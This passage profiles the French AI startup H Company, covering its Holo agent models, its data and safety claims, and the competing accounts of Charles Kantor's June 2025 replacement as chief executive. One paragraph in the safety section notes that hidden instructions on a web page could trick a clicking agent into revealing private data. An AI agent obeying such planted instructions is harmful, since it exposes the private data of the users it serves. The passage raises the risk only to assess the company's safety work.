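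Kantor told Sifted that agents needed good open models, which anyone can download and adapt, if they were to advance quickly. He noted that Meta's open Llama models had soon followed ChatGPT. H acted on this by releasing Holo-1, but the model was a further-trained version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the best results required OpenAI's GPT-4o. H showed that a European team could build a competitive agent, but it relied on Chinese and American models, so its work is mixed evidence for European leadership. Kantor was cautious about H's prospects, telling Sifted that it had "a chance in this competition" if its technology stayed among the best.

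Data protection was another part of the European pitch. Davies reports that H trained all its models on synthetic data, which computers generate to resemble real data, and that this helped it comply with European privacy law. But according to the paper, about 39% of Holo1's training data was pages H had collected from the public internet, and only about 1% was purpose-built synthetic pages. Other parts of the data were also partly machine-generated, including many of the descriptions attached to the real pages, and H may have been referring to these.

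### Safety

In *Runner H* (2025), the announcement of its first agent, H Company promised to make sure that the agent operated "safely and reliably" and said that there was more to come on its research. But the Holo1 paper included only one safety test, which measured how often the models produced toxic text. Evaluators flagged 1.5% of the larger model's responses, compared with 0.5% for the Qwen model it started from. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 3.7% to 2.1%. Andreux and colleagues concluded that training had preserved the original models' safety well, which is generous given that the larger model's rate tripled.

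An agent that can click also poses greater dangers than toxic text. For example, hidden instructions on a web page may trick it into revealing private data, or it may buy the wrong thing. Kantor did not address either risk in his published remarks to Bloomberg, Euronews and Sifted, or say who would be responsible for the damage. He also did not explain how people would stay in control of the superintelligence that H said it was working towards. His example of the unsent e-mail works because a person can read a draft and judge whether it is right, which would be much harder with the work of a system more intelligent than its user.

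## Why was Kantor replaced in June 2025, and what followed?

Eight days after launching the three agents, Kantor gave up the top job at H. In H Company's *Governance Update* (2025), a four-sentence statement dated 11 June, he and Laurent Sifre announced that Gautier Cloix would be chief executive. Cloix had run the French business of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large firms. Bloomberg reported the change on 12 June and Sifted on 13 June, during VivaTech, a big technology fair in Paris. (Sifted's July profile gives 13 June as the date of the announcement itself, which is two days late.)

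H wrote that Kantor was still "an important shareholder" and would stay involved with the company "as such", meaning only as a shareholder. Leprince-Ringuet (2025), in *H Company CEO Charles Kantor replaced by former Palantir exec*, left out "as such" when quoting the sentence, which made it seem that Kantor would keep some part in running the company. H mentioned no operating role for him, gave no reason for the change, and didn't mention that he had been chief executive.

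Mike Benchimol, the chief operating officer, left two weeks later. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had made the decision himself "after an intense and hectic year" and wanted to explore AI, financial technology and other fields "from a clean slate", as Leprince-Ringuet (2025) reported in *H Company COO steps down two weeks after new CEO appointed*. He had joined about ten months earlier, just after three of the co-founders left, and had previously led operations at the insurer Alan and the payments company Checkout.com. Benchimol did not mention Kantor or Cloix in the passages Leprince-Ringuet quoted, though the timing suggests a link with Kantor's exit, and new chief executives often want to choose their own deputies.

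### The company's explanation

H presented the change as a commercial appointment. Cloix was to expand sales to large companies in Europe and elsewhere, now that H had products to sell. A spokesperson later told Sifted that the board and the leadership team had been talking to Cloix "for months" about winning large customers and growing faster. Cloix told Semafor, a news site, that he had been in touch with the founders and investors for most of the company's existence (Jones, 2025, *After founders flee hot French AI startup, new CEO wants to steady*).

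H needed someone who could sell. Early in 2025 it had not begun to commercialise Runner H, partly because most of its staff were researchers and engineers, according to a Sifted article that BeBeez republished. By June it was working with what Kantor called "a cohort" of businesses. Kantor had shown that he could recruit scientists and raise money, but nothing in his published record suggests that he had sold software to a large company, whereas Cloix had done so for about ten years.

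This explains the choice of Cloix better than it explains Kantor's exit. A company that only wants better sales can hire a head of sales, or move a founder to another senior post, as H did with Sifre a year later. Kantor was a co-founder with a large stake, and he had presented the company's products to the press the week before. It would be surprising for him to have no job at all afterward if sales had been the only issue.

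The spokesperson came close to admitting this by telling Sifted that "the reasons that pushed Charles Kantor to leave belong to him", which implies that he chose to leave for reasons of his own. Neither the spokesperson nor Cloix said when the talks turned to the chief executive role. Cloix may have been discussing a more junior position at first, or the board may have been looking for a new chief executive while Kantor was still preparing the launch.

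### The infrastructure plan

Sifted's unnamed sources gave a different reason, saying Kantor had split with the board over a plan for H to have its own AI infrastructure, which would have meant raising money "in the billion-euro range". One source said the project had already received funding offers of that size. Another said the board would have thought it the wrong time, given the company's "significant leadership issues".

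Sifted did not explain what the infrastructure would have consisted of. The term usually means data centres and the specialised chips in them, which companies need to train models and run them for customers. Sifted also did not name anyone who had made an offer or say how firm the offers were, and an expression of interest from an investor is much easier to get than a signed commitment.

Even the bottom of the range, a billion euros, was about five times everything H had raised. If H had sold new shares for that amount at its reported 2024 valuation of $370 million, the buyers would have owned about three-quarters of the company. A higher valuation would have diluted existing investors less, and H could have borrowed part of the money. But lenders would have had a claim on the company ahead of its shareholders, and H had only just started to earn revenue.

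The board had other reasons to hesitate. An investor wrote in early 2025 that H had enough cash for more than three years, so it had no urgent need to raise more. Its best published model at the time was small and built on one that Alibaba had already trained, and that kind of work takes far less computing power than training a large model from scratch. A billion euros of infrastructure would have made sense only if H planned something much bigger, such as building its own frontier models or running agents for a very large number of customers.

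Kantor may well have wanted that. He had been promising AGI since the company's launch, and in the November 2024 interview in Fortune (2024), he said that H had less money than its competitors and would have to raise more. A company that rents its computing power also depends on the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all working on their own agents. If the offers were real, he could reasonably have argued that H should take the money while investors were still enthusiastic.

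His biography in Stanford University's course catalogue, which describes his focus as "agentic AI systems and AGI infrastructure", gives Sifted's account some support. It must date from June 2025 or later, because it quotes Le Point's nickname for him and discusses his leadership of H in the past tense. If Kantor wrote or approved it, as seems likely, he was still presenting infrastructure as one of his main interests around the time he left, though this doesn't show that he quarrelled with the board about it.

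The rest of the account depends on one news outlet and on people whose interests are unknown. Sifted may have heard from both sides, since the claim about funding offers makes Kantor look good and the claim about bad timing makes the board look good. That would make the basic story more credible, because both sources took it for granted that the plan existed and that the board opposed it. H's spokesperson did not deny it in the reply that Sifted printed.

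### Theoretical research

Cloix offered a third explanation at the RAISE Summit in Paris on 9 July, his first public appearance as chief executive. Jones paraphrased him as saying that the founders who had left wanted to do more theoretical research. Jones did not specify which founders Cloix meant.

The description fits the three who left in August 2024 much better than Kantor. Tuyls and Perolat were specialists in multi-agent research, and Wierstra was to have been chief scientist. The Decoder reported that Tuyls cited "operational and business disagreements", which could include one about how much research a company should do before it has a product. Cloix was not working at H at the time but may have heard about the dispute from the people involved.

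But Kantor had spent his last weeks as chief executive launching commercial products, and nothing he said in public suggests that he wanted H to do more theory. Cloix may have been thinking of him in a looser sense, since expensive infrastructure would also have let H's researchers train more ambitious models. But he was more likely talking about the other three, or giving a polite, general answer when asked why so many founders had left.

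### How the accounts fit together

The company's explanation and Sifted's are compatible. A board that wanted H to sell its existing technology to large companies would for that reason have been drawn to Cloix and put off by a billion-euro plan. The order of events remains unclear. If the board was already talking to Cloix about the top job when Kantor proposed the plan, the plan was at most the final disagreement, and Kantor may even have hoped it would strengthen his position. If those talks began only after the board had rejected the plan, it was probably the main cause of his replacement.

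The first version looks somewhat more likely, because Sifted's sources had been complaining about H's leadership since early 2025. James (2026) recalled in *€66.5M in new funding for French companies*, an issue of a newsletter on French startups, that even in H's early days employees seemed confused about what it was making. Sifted's July profile also referred to "leadership issues", which suggests that the board had doubts about more than one project. But these complaints were about the management as a whole, and a former employee told Sifted that Kantor was "not necessarily the problem here."

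It is also unclear whether Kantor resigned or the board removed him. The spokesperson's remark suggests that he resigned. Sifted first reported that H was replacing him, but its July headline described him as "stepping down". The difference may have been small in practice, because a chief executive who has lost the board's support often resigns before it can dismiss him. Kantor also did not own enough of H to win a shareholder vote alone.

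Kantor has not publicly given his own account. The closest is the 11 June statement, issued in his and Sifre's names, which described both as "fully committed". Sifted's profile quotes him only from an interview before the change. Departing executives often sign agreements that limit what they can say, and as a shareholder he would also lose money if he damaged the company, so his silence is not good evidence for either side.

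### H under Cloix

Cloix brought a way of working from Palantir, whose "forward-deployed engineers" build software at a customer's offices with the people who will use it. He told Semafor that H would serve two or three large customers in 2025, use their work to improve its model, and only then sell more widely. He expected most of these customers to be European, and said that Amazon, Samsung and LVMH, the luxury group run by H investor Bernard Arnault, had shown interest.

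This plan was narrower than Kantor's, but H was still building the same kind of product. Kantor had also aimed mainly at businesses, although he had released a free version of Runner H for consumers. Cloix wanted H to become a world leader in what Semafor printed as "compute use", though he almost certainly said "computer use". The error makes him sound as though he shared Kantor's interest in computing power.

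H also kept releasing new models. Holo3 came out in March 2026 and completed about 79% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test in which agents use ordinary desktop software. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly a tenth of the cost. Holo4 followed on 28 September. *Holo4* (Theillard, 2026) presents it as a model for "generalist" computer-use agents. It can write and run code, and it can call other programs directly as well as click through their screens. H reported a score of 85.2% on OSWorld for the 27-billion-parameter version, which is about four times the size of the larger Holo1 model.

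The company did all this without raising a billion euros. In 2026 its announced funding still totaled $220 million, and it had about 90 employees, up from 70 when Kantor left. The board's refusal looks reasonable, since H could evidently keep improving its agents without the money. But this doesn't prove the board was right, because Kantor's plan may have been meant for a different kind of company, and nobody can say what H would have built with five times the funding.

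H soon returned to consumers. In June 2026, Journal du Net's *HoloTab* (2026) covered a free Google Chrome extension that lets an agent carry out tedious web tasks. By then, according to James, H was also offering its agents to businesses for a very broad range of work, from approving loans to managing inventory.

Sifre stepped down as chief technology officer in May 2026 to head H's scientific council, a non-operating role. None of the five founders has run any part of the company since. James found this ironic because Cloix had told Euronews six months earlier that Europe had the talent and the question was how to retain it. Sifre's reasons are not public, so his move is little help in judging whether Kantor caused H's earlier troubles.

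Cloix was still in charge on 7 December 2026, when the French technology site Clubic published an interview with him about how H protects its customers' data and when a human makes the final decision. The site's summary of Boero (2026), in *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran*, describes an agent that clicks through a company's software but stops before placing an order. This rule is more specific than any Kantor gave for purchases, and it covers one of the actions that are hardest to undo.

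### Kantor since June 2025

Kantor has largely disappeared from the news, and by early December 2026 the English- and French-language press had reported no new company, job or investment of his. He could have started something without publicity. If so, the first trace would probably be an entry in a company register. In July 2025 Sifted wrote that he might begin another very ambitious project or take a break after a difficult year. A source close to him said that he had dined at the Élysée, the French president's residence, and had left H with "a pretty stacked address book".

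The biography in Stanford's catalogue is the only source that hints at a new occupation. It calls him an "investor" but names no investments. Its last line still lists him as a "Venture Resident" at Stanford, which is probably an old title, since The Org lists the residency as ending in 2023. The academic years at the top of the page, which run up to 2025–2026, are links for browsing the catalogue and don't show that he teaches. Somebody updated the text in June 2025 or later, but that may only mean he still had access to his old profile.

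Such profiles can stay out of date for a long time, and The Org's profile still lists Kantor as H's chief executive. His shareholding is better documented. H confirmed it in June 2025, and Sifted did so again that July. Neither gave its size then, and he may have sold some or all of it since.
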